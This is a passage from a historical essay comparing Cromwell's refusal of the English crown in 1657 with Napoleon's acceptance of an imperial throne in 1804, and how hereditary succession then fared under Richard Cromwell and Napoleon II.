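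Other writers continued to discuss heredity. In 1801 a two-volume work on how to make revolutions useful, later attributed to the abbé Bonnet, treated heredity as the natural result of concentrating power in one man. A bibliographer claimed in 1822 that Napoleon had written the chapter on heredity himself. D'Onofrio is wary of this claim because it apparently came from an 1814 almanac whose publisher may have wanted to please the restored monarchy. Napoleon's public answer in those years was that his natural heir was the French people, according to Lentz in *The proclamation of Empire by the Sénat Conservateur*.

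### The Cadoudal conspiracy

War with Britain resumed in May 1803. That August a British ship landed Georges Cadoudal, a Breton royalist leader, on the coast of Normandy. He planned to attack Napoleon on the road with a band of armed men, and a Bourbon prince was to come to France and take power. Charles Pichegru, once a famous general of the Republic, joined him in January 1804. Pichegru tried to recruit Moreau, who met him but would not work for the Bourbons.

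The police learned of the plan from a prisoner at the end of January. By 9 March they had arrested Moreau, Pichegru and Cadoudal, but they had not found the prince. Napoleon sent troops across the Rhine into Baden to seize the Duke of Enghien, a member of the Bourbon family, and had him shot on 21 March after a hurried military trial. No good evidence linked Enghien to the plot. Pichegru was found strangled in his cell in April, and Cadoudal went to the guillotine in June. He reportedly said that he had come to give France a king and had given it an emperor.

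Lentz shows how the government brought this about. It sent the Senate documents proving that Britain had paid for the conspiracy. A committee of senators proposed only to congratulate Napoleon on his escape. Fouché, now a senator, told his colleagues that they had to go further and hinted that he had discussed it with Napoleon. They appointed a second committee, whose address urged the "Great Man" to make his work as immortal as his glory. Napoleon replied that he would think about it. Meanwhile, his supporters organised petitions from the army and local councils, which looked like a demand from the whole nation. The motions and votes that created the Empire followed within weeks.

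Cadoudal's and Sindercombe's plots were both real and backed by foreign money, and both governments worked hard to exploit them. Politicians in each country had already been thinking about a crown, and the plots gave them a better reason for one.

### The argument of 31 December 1804

Four weeks after his coronation, Napoleon explained the change to the Legislative Body in a statement translated in *Napoleon's Account of the Internal Situation of France in 1804* (1906). A plot by "an implacable government", he said, had nearly thrown France back into civil war, and had made people think about how to prevent it. His reasoning can be set out as follows:

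1. Divided power is impotent and at odds with itself.
2. Power granted for short periods is too uncertain for long undertakings.
3. Power granted to one person for life ends with him and leaves anarchy behind.
4. Therefore only hereditary power can save a great nation.

The Directory is the obvious evidence for the first premise, since three directors had used troops against the other two in 1797. But the twelve-man Committee of Public Safety, though brutal, was effective enough to organise the armies that drove back the invaders in 1793 and 1794. England's Rump had also governed without a single head while its army conquered Ireland and Scotland. Even if true, the premise supports only having a single ruler, which France had had since 1799, and has no bearing on who should succeed him.

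Napoleon's own record counts against the second premise. Later in the same statement he boasted of the civil code, which he had begun in 1800, when his term of office was limited to ten years. He also reached his settlement with the Church and reformed the administration in that same short period. Uncertainty would have mattered more as the end of the term in 1809 approached, because creditors and foreign governments might have waited to see who came next. The government could have dealt with that by electing a successor a year or two early.

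The third premise is the strongest. A ruler who makes all important decisions himself leaves a dangerous gap when he dies, and Cadoudal's whole plan depended on it. But Napoleon's earlier choices had largely created that gap. In 1799 he had held a fixed term, and the Senate had the power to elect consuls. He had then made himself consul for life, which made it impossible to predict when a successor would be needed, and he now offered heredity as the solution. Even in 1804 France had a procedure for choosing a successor. The constitution of 1802 allowed Napoleon to present one to the Senate, but he had not publicly done so.

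Napoleon's conclusion that hereditary rule was the only solution left out the alternatives, including an elected successor. Poland was the standard warning against elections, because foreign powers bribed and bullied its nobles each time they chose a king, until its neighbours divided up the whole country. The United States was a better precedent, since John Adams had handed the presidency to a bitter rival without violence in 1801. But the American army was tiny, while an election in France after Napoleon's death would have taken place among ambitious generals with large armies, so his fear of a contest was reasonable.

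A council could have governed until a successor was chosen. Hereditary monarchies also need councils when the heir is a child, and the constitution of 1804 set detailed rules for a regency.

The last alternative was a return to government by elected assemblies. The *Parallèle* at least considered it, but equated assemblies with the Terror. The chambers of 1795 to 1799 were nothing like the Terror. They were weak, partly because soldiers had twice overturned them with Napoleon's help.

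The advantage of hereditary rule is that everyone knows in advance who the next ruler will be. Nobody has to campaign or bargain, and officials can obey the new ruler immediately. This works only if people expect one another to accept the heir. They do so from habit in an old monarchy, but a new dynasty has no such habit to rely on. Napoleon himself had made roughly this objection to Roederer in 1800.

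### Does an heir deter assassins?

The claim that an heir protects the ruler can be tested with a small calculation. Suppose that an assassin weighs up

k × d × G − (1 − k) × L

where

- k is the chance that the attempt kills the ruler,
- d is the chance that the regime then collapses,
- G is what its collapse is worth to the assassin, and
- L is what he loses if the attempt fails.

As an example with invented numbers, let k be 0.3, G be 100 and L be 20. The expected loss from failure is then 0.7 × 20 = 14. If there is no heir and the regime has a 60% chance of collapsing, the expected benefit is 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 18, so the attempt is worth making. If a capable heir reduces the chance of collapse to 20%, the expected benefit falls to 6, and the attempt is no longer worth making. With these numbers, an heir removes the incentive to attack by lowering the chance of collapse below about 47%.

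| Situation | Chance of collapse | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No heir | 60% | +4 |
| Capable adult heir, publicly known | 20% | −8 |
| Infant heir | 50% | +1 |
| Adult heir, but the assassin also values the death itself at 30 | 20% | +1 |

The infant heir gives the ruler little protection in this example, because enemies can expect a weak regency. Even an able heir gives no protection if he is kept secret, because the assassin does not know about him and still assumes the 60% figure.

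The last row describes someone who wants the ruler dead whatever happens next. Sexby had political aims, but he also believed that killing a tyrant was right in itself. By October 1809 the Empire had been hereditary for five years, but that did not deter Friedrich Staps, a German student who tried to get close to Napoleon at a parade near Vienna with a kitchen knife under his coat. Napoleon offered to pardon him if he apologised. Staps answered that he would try again, and a firing squad shot him.

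An heir also creates a new danger, which political scientists call the crown-prince problem. He is the one person certain to gain from the ruler's early death. Suppose the throne is worth 100 to him, a failed plot would lose him 20, and his access to the ruler gives him an even chance of killing the ruler and taking the throne. Plotting is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 on average. An heir who is sure of his place and values waiting at 60 will wait. If he thinks someone may displace him, waiting might be worth only 30, which gives him a reason to act.

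Napoleon's first heirs under the law of 1804 were in this position. His brothers Joseph and Louis were grown men, and either would lose his place if Napoleon had a son or adopted a nephew. Napoleon wanted to adopt Louis's small son, but Louis objected to being passed over in favour of his own child. There is no good evidence that either brother plotted to kill Napoleon, so the danger should not be exaggerated. A ruler can reduce this danger by keeping his heir away from the army and the government. But an heir who has never commanded anything is less likely to hold the regime together, which gives assassins outside the family more reason to try.

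## Why Cromwell refused a crown and Napoleon accepted one

Parliament offered Cromwell a crown in 1657 partly to bring him under control. He argued about it for more than five weeks, then refused the title and accepted nearly everything else in the offer. The French Senate also tried to attach conditions to a throne in 1804, but Napoleon took the throne and suppressed the conditions.

### The offer of 1657

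Sir Christopher Packe, a London alderman, brought the proposal into the Commons on 23 February 1657. Lambert and most of the other soldiers in the House opposed it, but on 25 March the members voted 123 to 62 to offer Cromwell the crown. They presented the Humble Petition and Advice to him on 31 March in the Banqueting House at Whitehall, from which Charles I had walked out to his execution. *Recording, Reporting and Printing the Cromwellian ‘Kingship Debates’ of 1657* recounts that Cromwell declined on 3 April. The Commons renewed the offer three days later and on 9 April appointed a committee of ninety-nine members to hear and answer his doubts.

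The crown came with a constitution that strengthened Parliament. Parliament would meet at least once every three years, and only the House could exclude an elected member, which would have ended the council's purges. Cromwell would nominate a second chamber of forty to seventy members, subject to the Commons' approval. He would need Parliament's approval to appoint new privy councillors and, while it was sitting, its consent to use the army. In return he would have a permanent income of £1.3 million a year, including £1 million for the army and navy, and he would name his successor.

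### Why a king would have been easier to control

Over several centuries, judges and parliaments had settled much of what an English king could do. A Lord Protector's powers were defined only by the Instrument of Government, which officers had written and many lawyers did not regard as law. Smith quotes a newsletter of February 1654, weeks into the Protectorate, reporting that many of the judges thought the new office inconsistent with the law.

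Members of the committee put this to Cromwell on 16 April. William Lenthall, a senior judge and former Speaker, said that a Protector lacked the well-defined powers of a king. Sir Richard Onslow argued that a king was more accountable to the people. Sly, in *The Empire of your Virtues Reacheth Far*, observes that such definitions both grant power and limit it. A subject who thought a king had overstepped could cite precedents, but a subject who thought the same of a Protector could cite only a recent document that the Protector's own supporters had written.

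The members were also protecting themselves. An act of 1495 shielded people who obeyed the king in possession of the throne, even if a rival later replaced him, but it did not mention Protectors. Lord Broghill, one of the main promoters of the crown, told Cromwell that the act would cover everyone who served him as king. Broghill also compared Charles Stuart and the crown to a divorced couple, who might marry again unless one of them had married someone else.

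His legal point was sound. When Sir Henry Vane, a leading member of the Rump, pleaded the act of 1495 at his treason trial in 1662, the judges held that it protected only those who had served a king, and Vane was beheaded.

### Cromwell's replies

The committee met Cromwell five times between 11 and 21 April. On four other days its members went to Whitehall and he sent them away, usually because he had a cold. Burton, a committee member, complained after the 20 April meeting of "a dark speech", more confused than the one before.

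Cromwell agreed with the lawyers that the law needed the office of a king but denied that it needed the name. Since Parliament was offering him the office, he said, it could attach that office to the title of Protector and give the title the same legal force. Sherwood treats this as the core of his case. It was a good reply, because an act of Parliament could have extended the law of 1495, or any other, to a Protector. The lawyers could still object that people had obeyed kings for centuries, and that a title Parliament had just redefined would be easier to redefine again.

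On 13 April he told the committee that its legal arguments showed a crown to be convenient but not necessary. He had always defended his irregular acts as necessary, and a week later he conceded that he had taken power without legal consent "upon principles of necessity". In 1654 he had used this argument to justify the power he held, but now he applied the same test to the crown and found that the crown did not meet it.

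Cromwell also objected on religious grounds. He said that Providence had laid aside the title of king, and "I would not build Jericho again." In the Bible, Joshua curses any man who rebuilds Jericho after God has destroyed it. Cromwell said he was ready to serve as a constable, the parish officer who kept the peace, but not as a king.

The committee had answers to this too. Onslow said that God's reasons were hidden and therefore "not a rule to walk by". Colonel Jones warned that a ruler who justified himself by providence would not need to consult Parliament. The warning applied to most of Cromwell's career, although this time he was appealing to providence to refuse the crown.

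Cromwell may sound more hesitant in the surviving accounts than he was. They go back to the committee's report, which Burton helped to write up. The members could supply notes of their speeches and polish them, while Cromwell usually spoke without notes and others took down what they thought they heard. *Recording, Reporting and Printing* concludes that the committee never took his scruples seriously. He had said repeatedly that he could not in good conscience accept the title, but its members still expected him to give way.

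### The officers say no

On 27 February, about a hundred officers had asked Cromwell to refuse the crown. He complained at that meeting of being their drudge, and reminded them that some of them had offered him the title of king in 1653. He said he cared for it as little as they did, and called it a feather in a hat.

The three most important opponents of the crown were hard for Cromwell to ignore. Lambert had written the constitution that made him Protector. Charles Fleetwood was his son-in-law, and Desborough had married his sister. All three sat on the council and commanded troops.

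Even so, people close to Cromwell thought he would accept. Francis Russell wrote to Cromwell's son Henry on 27 April that his father was coming "out of the cloudes" and would take the kingly power. According to Edmund Ludlow's memoirs, though Ludlow was not present, Cromwell told Desborough early in May that he had decided to be king. Desborough replied that he would not act against him but could no longer serve him, and Fleetwood and Lambert took the same position. Desborough then spoke to Thomas Pride, who had purged the Commons in 1648, and Pride had the minister John Owen draft a petition.

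A group of officers delivered this petition to the Commons on the morning of 8 May. They said they had risked their lives against monarchy and would do so again, and asked the members to stop pressing their general to take the title. Cromwell met the members in the Banqueting House the same day and told them he could not undertake the government as king. The French ambassador reported that only a day earlier most people had expected him to accept.

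### A Protector with royal powers

Parliament replaced the word "King" with "Lord Protector" and asked a committee to decide the limits of the office. Sherwood follows its discussions through the letters of John Thurloe, Cromwell's secretary of state. Some members proposed that the Protector should have the lawful powers of an English king and no others. They feared that people would otherwise regard him as a military officer with a king's privileges but none of a king's obligations to respect his subjects' liberty. Opponents of kingship wanted to define the office from the beginning, but they gave up because this seemed "an endless business". Lambert and his fellow councillor Colonel William Sydenham objected even to wording that implied a king's powers without using the word "king".

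The committee agreed on wording under which Cromwell held "the office of chief magistrate" and governed according to the Petition and the laws. Englishmen had also used the phrase "chief magistrate" for their kings. Cromwell consented on 25 May.

One article still referred to laws passed in the name of a king, and Sydenham asked the House to remove it. George Downing, who had promoted the crown, preferred to leave it in, because Cromwell's conscience might yet "receive conviction". Major-General William Jephson suggested an act to remove the four letters of "king" from the alphabet. Parliament left the article out when it printed the text, so the article numbers jump from 14 to 16.

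The investiture of 26 June used royal robes and the coronation chair, but the Speaker of the Commons conducted it and told Cromwell that Parliament had now settled his title. Cromwell later created hereditary peers, a royal power the Petition did not mention. In May 1658 a newsletter reported that the master of his wardrobe was having two velvet caps made, of a kind worn only by princes, and at his funeral that November his effigy wore a crown.

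### Explaining the refusal

Cromwell consistently cited conscience, from his first refusal to his last, but his objection was narrower than he sometimes implied. Sherwood points out that in the Jericho speech Cromwell said God had struck down the title, not the office. He also sat in the coronation chair that June, which he would hardly have done if he thought God had condemned monarchy altogether.

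Fear of splitting the army explains the timing better. If Russell and Ludlow were right, Cromwell was ready to accept until the officers told him what they would do, and he refused on the day their petition arrived. But he dismissed Lambert that July without any trouble from the troops, which seems to count against this explanation. The Venetian envoy Francesco Giavarina had a good answer. He reported that the ordinary soldiers objected only to the title, were satisfied once Cromwell had refused it, and took no interest when officers told them that he now had a king's power anyway. If he was right, the refusal itself weakened Lambert by removing the one issue on which the men might have followed him.

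Cromwell's conscience and the army's opposition are hard to separate as reasons for his refusal. On 13 April he told the committee that many honest, godly men who had served him faithfully could not accept the title, and he asked Parliament not to force it on them. He believed that God had worked through these men, so their opposition was both a military risk and, to him, a sign of God's will.

A third explanation is that Cromwell preferred the less limited office. Sly argues that the refusal may have been strategic, because Cromwell could stretch a Protector's powers more easily than a king's. Smith cites a report by the Venetian ambassador in Paris that Cromwell's ambassador, presumably Sir William Lockhart, had told him much the same in March. Lockhart was defending Cromwell's reputation. In April he wrote, in a letter quoted in History Today's *Offering the Crown to Cromwell*, that contempt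 for a crown would make Cromwell more honourable than anyone who wore one.

This explanation is the weakest. Cromwell knew the legal arguments well enough to have seen the advantage, but he accepted the Petition's other terms, including those on councillors, elected members and control of the army. The committee then bound his office to the ordinary laws of England. The title alone could have given him only a little freedom.

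Jonathan Fitzgibbons argues that the crown offered to Cromwell was not hereditary, which helps explain why he took so long to decide more than why he refused. Cromwell had told Parliament in January 1655 that he would have rejected a hereditary office, because nobody can know whether a man's son will be wise or a fool. He could have refused a hereditary crown at once for that reason. Parliament removed the objection by letting him choose his successor, and Smith thinks this may have made his dilemma worse.

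Cromwell probably had real scruples about taking the crown, though not strong ones, and the officers' opposition decided the matter. He may not have considered his refusal final. A royalist agent heard that he had promised his monarchist friends to revive the plan once he could "weed out" its opponents. Royalists had their own reasons to believe such stories, but members of Cromwell's circle also hoped he would revive it.

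### How Fouché prepared the Empire

Napoleon's supporters wanted to please him more than to restrain him. Fouché had lost the ministry of police in 1802 after quietly disapproving of the move towards monarchy, but he supported it in 1804. Thiers, in *Histoire du Consulat et de l'Empire*, describes him pursuing Napoleon to his country house at Malmaison that March to urge him to take the crown. Fouché got his ministry back in July. The campaign's organisers did not want French newspapers to raise the subject, because everyone knew that the police controlled them, so they planted articles in the English press reporting that sensible people in France longed for a hereditary ruler, then used them in France.

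The Senate adopted its appeal to the "Great Man" on 27 March. Cambacérès, who usually presided there, first learned of it when he heard it read out. The senators had several reasons to agree. Many of them thought a monarchy would protect what they had gained from the Revolution, and they did not want the army to act first. Napoleon also still had many of the rich senatorships to give away.

Cambacérès had already told Napoleon privately that he opposed the plan. He thought that republicans would resent losing even the name of a republic, and royalists a throne without a Bourbon on it. He also thought that Napoleon, whose power was already unlimited, would gain only a title, and that changing the name of a thing could be more dangerous than changing the thing itself. Cromwell had received similar advice in 1652, if the lawyer Bulstrode Whitelocke's account of their conversation is true. Whitelocke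 said he told Cromwell that the title of king would add nothing to his power, and would turn a dispute between monarchy and republic into a choice between Cromwell and Stuart.

Napoleon answered that France wanted a king and would take a Bourbon if it could not have a Bonaparte. He also said that his soldiers might proclaim him emperor in their camps, and that he did not want to look like a Roman emperor chosen by his guards. Cambacérès disagreed but did nothing to stop him. According to Thiers, Cambacérès told Lebrun on the way back to Paris that the new monarchy would not last. He said that France had fought Europe to give it republics and would now exhaust itself fighting to give it kings from Napoleon's family.

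### The army's opinion, on request

Napoleon took almost a month to reply to the Senate, and he used the time to make sure the army and the foreign courts would accept him. The king of Prussia promised at once to recognise him. Austria agreed in principle but wanted France to recognise an Austrian imperial title in return.

Cities, electoral colleges and regiments sent addresses of support. Thiers admits that officials solicited many of them but also finds a real movement of opinion. He quotes one from the electoral college of the Var, in the south, that asked for institutions to perpetuate power in Napoleon's family. *Napoleon and the Foundation of the Empire*, however, examines the addresses from the Var and four other departments as printed in the official newspaper, the *Moniteur*, and finds that none of them asked for hereditary rule, although the one from the Yonne hinted at it. Either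 Thiers used a fuller text or the newspaper cut the passage.

General Jean-de-Dieu Soult, who commanded one of the camps on the Channel coast, wrote that his generals and colonels all wanted a new form of government and were ready to make Napoleon emperor. But in a letter of 17 April he wrote, "You ordered me, general, to report" on the army's opinion. The same article cites an officer who felt obliged to sign one of the petitions. Many soldiers probably did want an emperor, since Napoleon had brought them victory and promotion. But we cannot tell from the addresses how many did, because refusing to sign would have been conspicuous and could have damaged a man's career.

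On 25 April Napoleon finally answered the Senate and invited it to tell him its "entire thought".

### Curée's motion and Carnot's speech

The senators deliberated in private, but the organisers wanted a public debate, so they chose the Tribunate, the last assembly that could still discuss anything openly. They chose Jean-François Curée, a former republican, to propose the motion. Some accounts date the motion to 28 April 1804 and others to 30 April because, according to Thiers, Curée put it before the Tribunate on Saturday 28 April and the debate began on Monday 30 April.

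Curée's draft motion made the throne hereditary in the Bonaparte family, but Napoleon, who was on bad terms with his brothers, read it in advance and limited the succession to his own descendants. The Tribunate's president, a friend of Joseph Bonaparte, quietly put the family back in before Curée presented the text, calculating that Napoleon would not dare to alter it once it was public.

Speaker after speaker supported the motion. Lazare Carnot was the only tribune to speak and vote against it. He had organised the Republic's armies in 1793 and 1794, had been one of the two directors driven out in September 1797, and had opposed the life consulate in 1802.

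Carnot began by praising Napoleon. If France needed a hereditary ruler, he said, it would be mad to choose anyone else, least of all a Bourbon. But he asked whether the only way to reward Napoleon's services was to sacrifice French liberty. He also disputed the claim that monarchy brought peace. Rome, he argued, had been as troubled under its emperors as under the republic, and the French monarchy's history had been as stormy as any republic's. In his view, the bloodshed of the 1790s showed at most that a new state might need a temporary dictator. Napoleon already had that power and could use it to prepare the country for freedom. Carnot cited the United States as proof that a republic could be peaceful and happy. He also doubted that a crown would reconcile Europe to France, and asked whether the French would have to go to war to make other countries recognise it.

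He promised to obey the new law once it passed. "My heart tells me that liberty is possible," he said.

Thiers admired Carnot's courage but thought he had confused liberty with a republic, since a monarchy with good laws can be free and a republic can be oppressive. This is true in general, but it was a weak answer in 1804, when Napoleon was about to reject the laws that might have made his monarchy free. Thiers largely agreed with Carnot about the temporary dictatorship. He thought the life consulate had given Napoleon all the power he needed, and that a throne would only lead him to want more.

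### The Senate's conditions

The Tribunate adopted its resolution on 3 May and sent it to the Senate. The senators had been moving slowly and were embarrassed that the smaller assembly had overtaken them. Their vice-president, François de Neufchâteau, told the tribunes that Napoleon should accept for the nation's sake and not his own.

The senators now sent Napoleon a long memorandum of conditions. According to Lentz, they asked the new constitution to guarantee the independence of the main state bodies, personal freedom, freedom of the press and the responsibility of ministers. Napoleon was furious. He blamed the "ideologues", his name for liberal intellectuals, and complained that they were borrowing from the British constitution. Lentz says Napoleon forbade publication of the memorandum, but Thiers writes that the *Moniteur* printed all the Senate's acts the next day. The newspaper may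 have carried the Senate's formal address without the memorandum.

The final text kept a weak version of two of these guarantees. It set up two committees of seven senators each, one for personal liberty and one for the press. In Buffalo State's translation, a prisoner held for more than ten days without trial could petition the first committee. If the committee thought the detention unjustified, it could invite the minister to release him or put him on trial. After three invitations within a month, it could ask the Senate to meet and declare "strong presumptions" that he was arbitrarily detained. The Legislative Body could then accuse the minister before a special high court, but none of these bodies could order the prisoner's release.

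The press committee worked in the same way, but it had no authority over periodicals sold by subscription, so it did not protect newspapers, which mattered most in politics. The Emperor had to swear to respect political and civil liberty and to raise taxes only by law, but the constitution set no penalty for breaking the oath.

The rules of succession were much firmer. Napoleon could adopt a nephew only if he had no son and the nephew was at least eighteen, and none of his successors could adopt anyone. A prince who married without the Emperor's consent lost his right to succeed, and so did his descendants. Napoleon disliked the marriages of Lucien and Jérôme Bonaparte, and the constitution left both men out of the succession. If the lines of Napoleon, Joseph and Louis all died out, the Senate would choose a new emperor and the people would vote on the choice.

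The Senate passed the senatus-consulte on 18 May, with three votes against and two abstentions. The senators then drove to Saint-Cloud and greeted Napoleon as emperor.

### Why the answers differed

Cromwell's opponents were still in their posts when he refused the crown. Lambert, Fleetwood and Desborough had regiments, seats on the council and a network of officers who could agree on a petition within a day or two. Moreau, the French general best placed to lead an opposition, had been in prison since February. Thiers thinks that Moreau's fall taught others the danger of resisting.

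The French army was less united than its addresses suggested. At Moreau's trial, which opened ten days after the Senate's vote, General Claude Lecourbe walked into court with Moreau's small son, held him up and told the soldiers to look at the son of their general. In the *Memoirs of Napoleon Bonaparte*, Bourrienne says every soldier present stood and presented arms, and he believed one word from Moreau would have broken up the court. Bourrienne often exaggerates, but the judges did give Moreau only two years in prison. Napoleon let him leave for America instead, which left officers who disliked the Empire without a leader.

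The two crowns also affected the generals' careers differently. Lambert had hoped the council might elect him the next Protector, but under the Petition Cromwell would choose his own successor. The officers had already lost the major-generals' militia, and they could expect even less influence under a civilian monarchy. Napoleon offered his generals a share of the gains. The new constitution allowed for up to sixteen marshals of the Empire, and he appointed the first of them, including Soult, the day after he became emperor.

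"King" had a long history in English law, which is why the lawyers wanted the title and many soldiers hated it. Thiers says the French organisers preferred "emperor" to "king" because it sounded new and military, called up fewer memories of the old monarchy and suggested unlimited power. No French court had ever ruled on the limits of an emperor's power. Napoleon could therefore take a crown without the legal restraints attached to the one Cromwell was offered, and without asking his soldiers to accept the title they had fought against.

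Finally, Parliament bargained better than the French Senate. Parliament needed Cromwell's consent to its constitution, and he needed its money for the war with Spain, so it required him to accept the whole Petition or none of it. When he refused the title, the members changed that one point and still made him agree to the rest. The French senators put their conditions in a separate memorandum, after the Tribunate had publicly called for an emperor. Napoleon needed only their votes, and they did not make those votes depend on his answer to the memorandum.

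## Whether hereditary succession worked

Supporters of a family succession had promised that it would preserve the founder's work, but in both countries it failed at the first attempt. Richard Cromwell governed for about eight months. Napoleon's son was emperor in name only, for about two weeks in 1815.

### How Richard became Protector

Ten days before Oliver Cromwell died, the people around him expected him to recover. John Thurloe, his secretary of state, wrote to Henry Cromwell on 24 August 1658 that the doctors saw no danger to Oliver's life (*State Papers, 1658*, British History Online). Charles Fleetwood told Henry in confidence the same day that Oliver had received some assurance from God that he would get better. If Oliver believed this, he had little reason to hurry to choose an heir.

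The Privy Council met on 3 September, the day Oliver Cromwell died, and resolved without dissent that he had named his son Richard as his successor, according to Archontology. Fitzgibbons (2010), in *‘Not in any doubtfull dispute’?*, found no sign of a nomination in private letters, official publications or parliamentary debates, and thinks the regime suffered because the councillors, rather than Cromwell, had chosen Richard. Larminie (2022), in *A month in politics*, still accepts that Cromwell nominated him.

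History Today's *Richard Cromwell Resigns as Lord Protector* suggests that members of the council may have liked Richard because he was neither a soldier nor a dominating figure. This is plausible, since no general on the council had to accept a rival as his master. Fleetwood and John Desborough both signed the proclamation of the new Protector, but they helped to bring him down less than eight months later.

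At first the succession worked as its supporters had hoped, and power passed to Richard in a day without a rising or an invasion. Thurloe reported that not a dog wagged its tongue, and loyal addresses arrived from all over the country. The addresses are weak evidence of support. One member of Parliament remarked that Charles Stuart could have had as many if he had landed at Dover with an army. But Vallance (2018), in *‘Cromwell’s trunks’*, argues that Richard had wider backing than historians sometimes allow.

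### An army and its debts

Richard was in his early thirties. He had served briefly in the army in 1647 and 1648 and had made little impression in his two parliaments. He now commanded tens of thousands of soldiers, many of whom had fought under his father, and headed a government that owed them months of pay.

General Monck sent Richard advice from Scotland in mid-September. He proposed merging regiments in pairs, which would free Richard from "some insolent spiritts" among the officers. He also recommended appointing leading country gentlemen to the Other House, the second chamber created in 1657. Fitzgibbons (2010), in *The Cromwellian ‘Other House’ and the Search for a Settlement, 1656-1659*, points out that Richard did neither, although he had thirteen vacancies to fill there. Richard needed money, so he summoned a Parliament for 27 January 1659.

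### The argument over his title

The government asked the Commons to pass a bill recognising Richard as Protector. In the debate of 9 February, which Burton recorded, members asked how Richard had acquired the office and what it included.

Colonel Kenrick asked whether Parliament would be giving the new Protector control of the militia and a veto over laws. He compared Parliament to a widow about to marry her servant, who would promise anything before the wedding and afterwards tell her that everything was his.

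Major-General William Packer had served Oliver for fourteen years before Oliver dismissed him and five of his captains for refusing to accept the Other House as a House of Lords. The bill stated that Richard had become Protector "by the death of his father", and Packer complained that this brought in "hereditary government by a side wind". He asked members to consider that they were handing over an army of forty or fifty thousand men, a navy and, by his figures, £1.9 million a year. He said they had trusted a good man before, and that man "had his temptations".

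Sir Henry Vane said that Richard could claim the office on only three grounds. The first was providence, meaning that he could keep whatever his sword could reach. The second was that he was the son of a conqueror, but Oliver had conquered on Parliament's behalf. The third was the Humble Petition and Advice, but that required someone to show the House that Oliver had nominated him, and nobody could. Vane suggested that Parliament should make Richard "a son by adoption" and give him the office on its own terms. He also warned that if members wanted the old form of government back, the Stuarts had a better claim to it.

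Serjeant Maynard, a lawyer who supported the bill, answered practically that "lawfully, or unlawfully, he came to be Protector." This was a reasonable argument for keeping the peace, but it would have equally supported anyone who overthrew Richard.

Richard's supporters nevertheless won the important votes. The Commons recognised him, subject to a closer definition of his powers. On 8 March the government won a division on the Other House by only seven votes, 195 to 188, but on the 28th members agreed by 198 to 125 to work with that chamber. Reece, in *Richard Cromwell*, thinks Richard's position looked secure by the end of the month.

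### Three weeks in April

On 6 April Fleetwood and other officers brought Richard a petition for their arrears and for indemnity, both of which soldiers had demanded in 1647. Packer had heard that the army's pay was forty weeks behind. The officers again insisted that they were not "a Mercenary Army". Richard received them warmly, and a government newspaper reported perfect harmony.

The officers were losing influence in Parliament. Fitzgibbons counts only thirteen serving army officers among the forty-two members of the Other House who attended that session, though critics called it a chamber of soldiers. When Richard and the Commons moved to stop the officers' council from meeting and to send its members back to their regiments, the generals in the Other House could only delay the measure.

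Richard then ordered the London regiments to rally to him, but most went to Fleetwood instead. In the early hours of 22 April the officers made him dissolve Parliament. The Rump returned on 7 May, and Richard resigned on the 25th. He stayed in Whitehall until July, afraid that his creditors would have him arrested if he went out. The Rump promised to pay his debts of nearly £30,000 but never did.

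Richard's own decisions contributed to his fall. Reece notes that Richard's supporters controlled the navy and the armies in Scotland, Ireland and Dunkirk, but he never tried to use them. Fitzgibbons also points out that Richard sided with Parliament, whereas his father dissolved it whenever it threatened the army's interests. But Oliver could favour the army and still dismiss Lambert or Packer when they opposed him, while Richard could not have dismissed Fleetwood. Giving way to the army earlier would therefore probably have kept Richard in office as the generals' dependant.

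A soldier might not have done better than Richard. Fleetwood became commander-in-chief after Richard fell, and the army expelled the Rump again in October, but by Christmas he had lost control of his troops.

### The Malet conspiracy

Napoleon divorced Joséphine in 1809 to get a legitimate son and then married Marie Louise, the Austrian emperor's daughter. Their son was born in March 1811 and received the title King of Rome. France now had a clear law of succession and an undisputed heir, both of which England had lacked in 1658.

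General Claude-François de Malet, a republican whom the police were holding in a private clinic, tested the hereditary succession on 23 October 1812, while Napoleon was in Russia. Malet escaped during the night and put on a general's uniform. According to LeMay's *The Conspiracy of General Malet, 1812*, he set out through the rain at half past two with two companions, one dressed as a captain and the other as a police commissioner. At a barracks he told Colonel Soulier that Napoleon was dead and showed him a forged decree in which the Senate abolished the Empire and set up a provisional government. Soulier handed over his men.

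*General Claude-François Malet* describes how Malet used them. He freed two generals from the prison of La Force and sent them to arrest the minister of police. Malet himself went to General Hulin, who commanded the Paris garrison, and shot him in the jaw when Hulin questioned the orders. Meanwhile, Nicolas Frochot, the prefect who ran the city's administration, began preparing a room for the provisional government. The plot collapsed that morning when two staff officers became suspicious and overpowered Malet. Six days later, a firing squad shot Malet and eleven others, including Soulier, who had believed the story.

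Executed Today asks why none of the officers who thought Napoleon was dead proclaimed his son, a question Napoleon himself reportedly asked when he heard the news during the retreat from Moscow. Part of the answer is that the officers had also seen Malet's forged Senate order abolishing the Empire. The Senate had created the Empire by decree in 1804, so it was easy to believe that another decree could end it. Under the old monarchy, officials would have assumed that the king's son was already king, and a paper saying otherwise would have looked like treason.

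The episode cannot show how France would have behaved if Napoleon had really died, because only a few people faced the choice and they had only a few hours to decide. But it alarmed him. *La conspiration du général Malet* (2012) calls it a severe blow to his legitimacy. In early 1813 he had the Senate pass new rules for a regency and appointed Marie Louise regent.

### Napoleon II

The regency lasted until the allied armies approached Paris in March 1814. Most of the regency council wanted Marie Louise and the child to stay, but Napoleon had ordered that his son must not fall into enemy hands, and mother and son left on the 29th. When the Senate deposed Napoleon a few days later, it also abolished his family's hereditary right to the throne.

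On 4 April Napoleon offered to abdicate in favour of his son. Tsar Alexander seemed willing to consider a regency, but that night Marshal Marmont's troops crossed to the allied lines, and Alexander then refused. The boy's grandfather, the Emperor of Austria, did not insist on his succession either. Napoleon had to renounce the throne for his heirs as well as himself.

Napoleon returned from exile in March 1815, lost the battle of Waterloo on 18 June and abdicated again on the 22nd, proclaiming his four-year-old son, who was living in Austria, Napoleon II. Lucien Bonaparte urged the upper chamber to recognise the boy at once, but one of its members, the Comte de Pontécoulant, objected to his age and his residence abroad. The next day the lower chamber accepted that the boy was emperor under the constitution. But the chambers had already chosen a commission of five to govern, and it issued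 its orders in the name of the French people. Its president was Fouché, who had worked hard for a hereditary throne in 1804. Louis XVIII was back in Paris by 8 July.

Foreign armies did more than any weakness in the law to keep Napoleon's young son from ruling. But whenever the boy's claim came up, Napoleon's own senators and deputies judged it by its usefulness to them rather than treating it as a right.

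### Eight centuries of European monarchs

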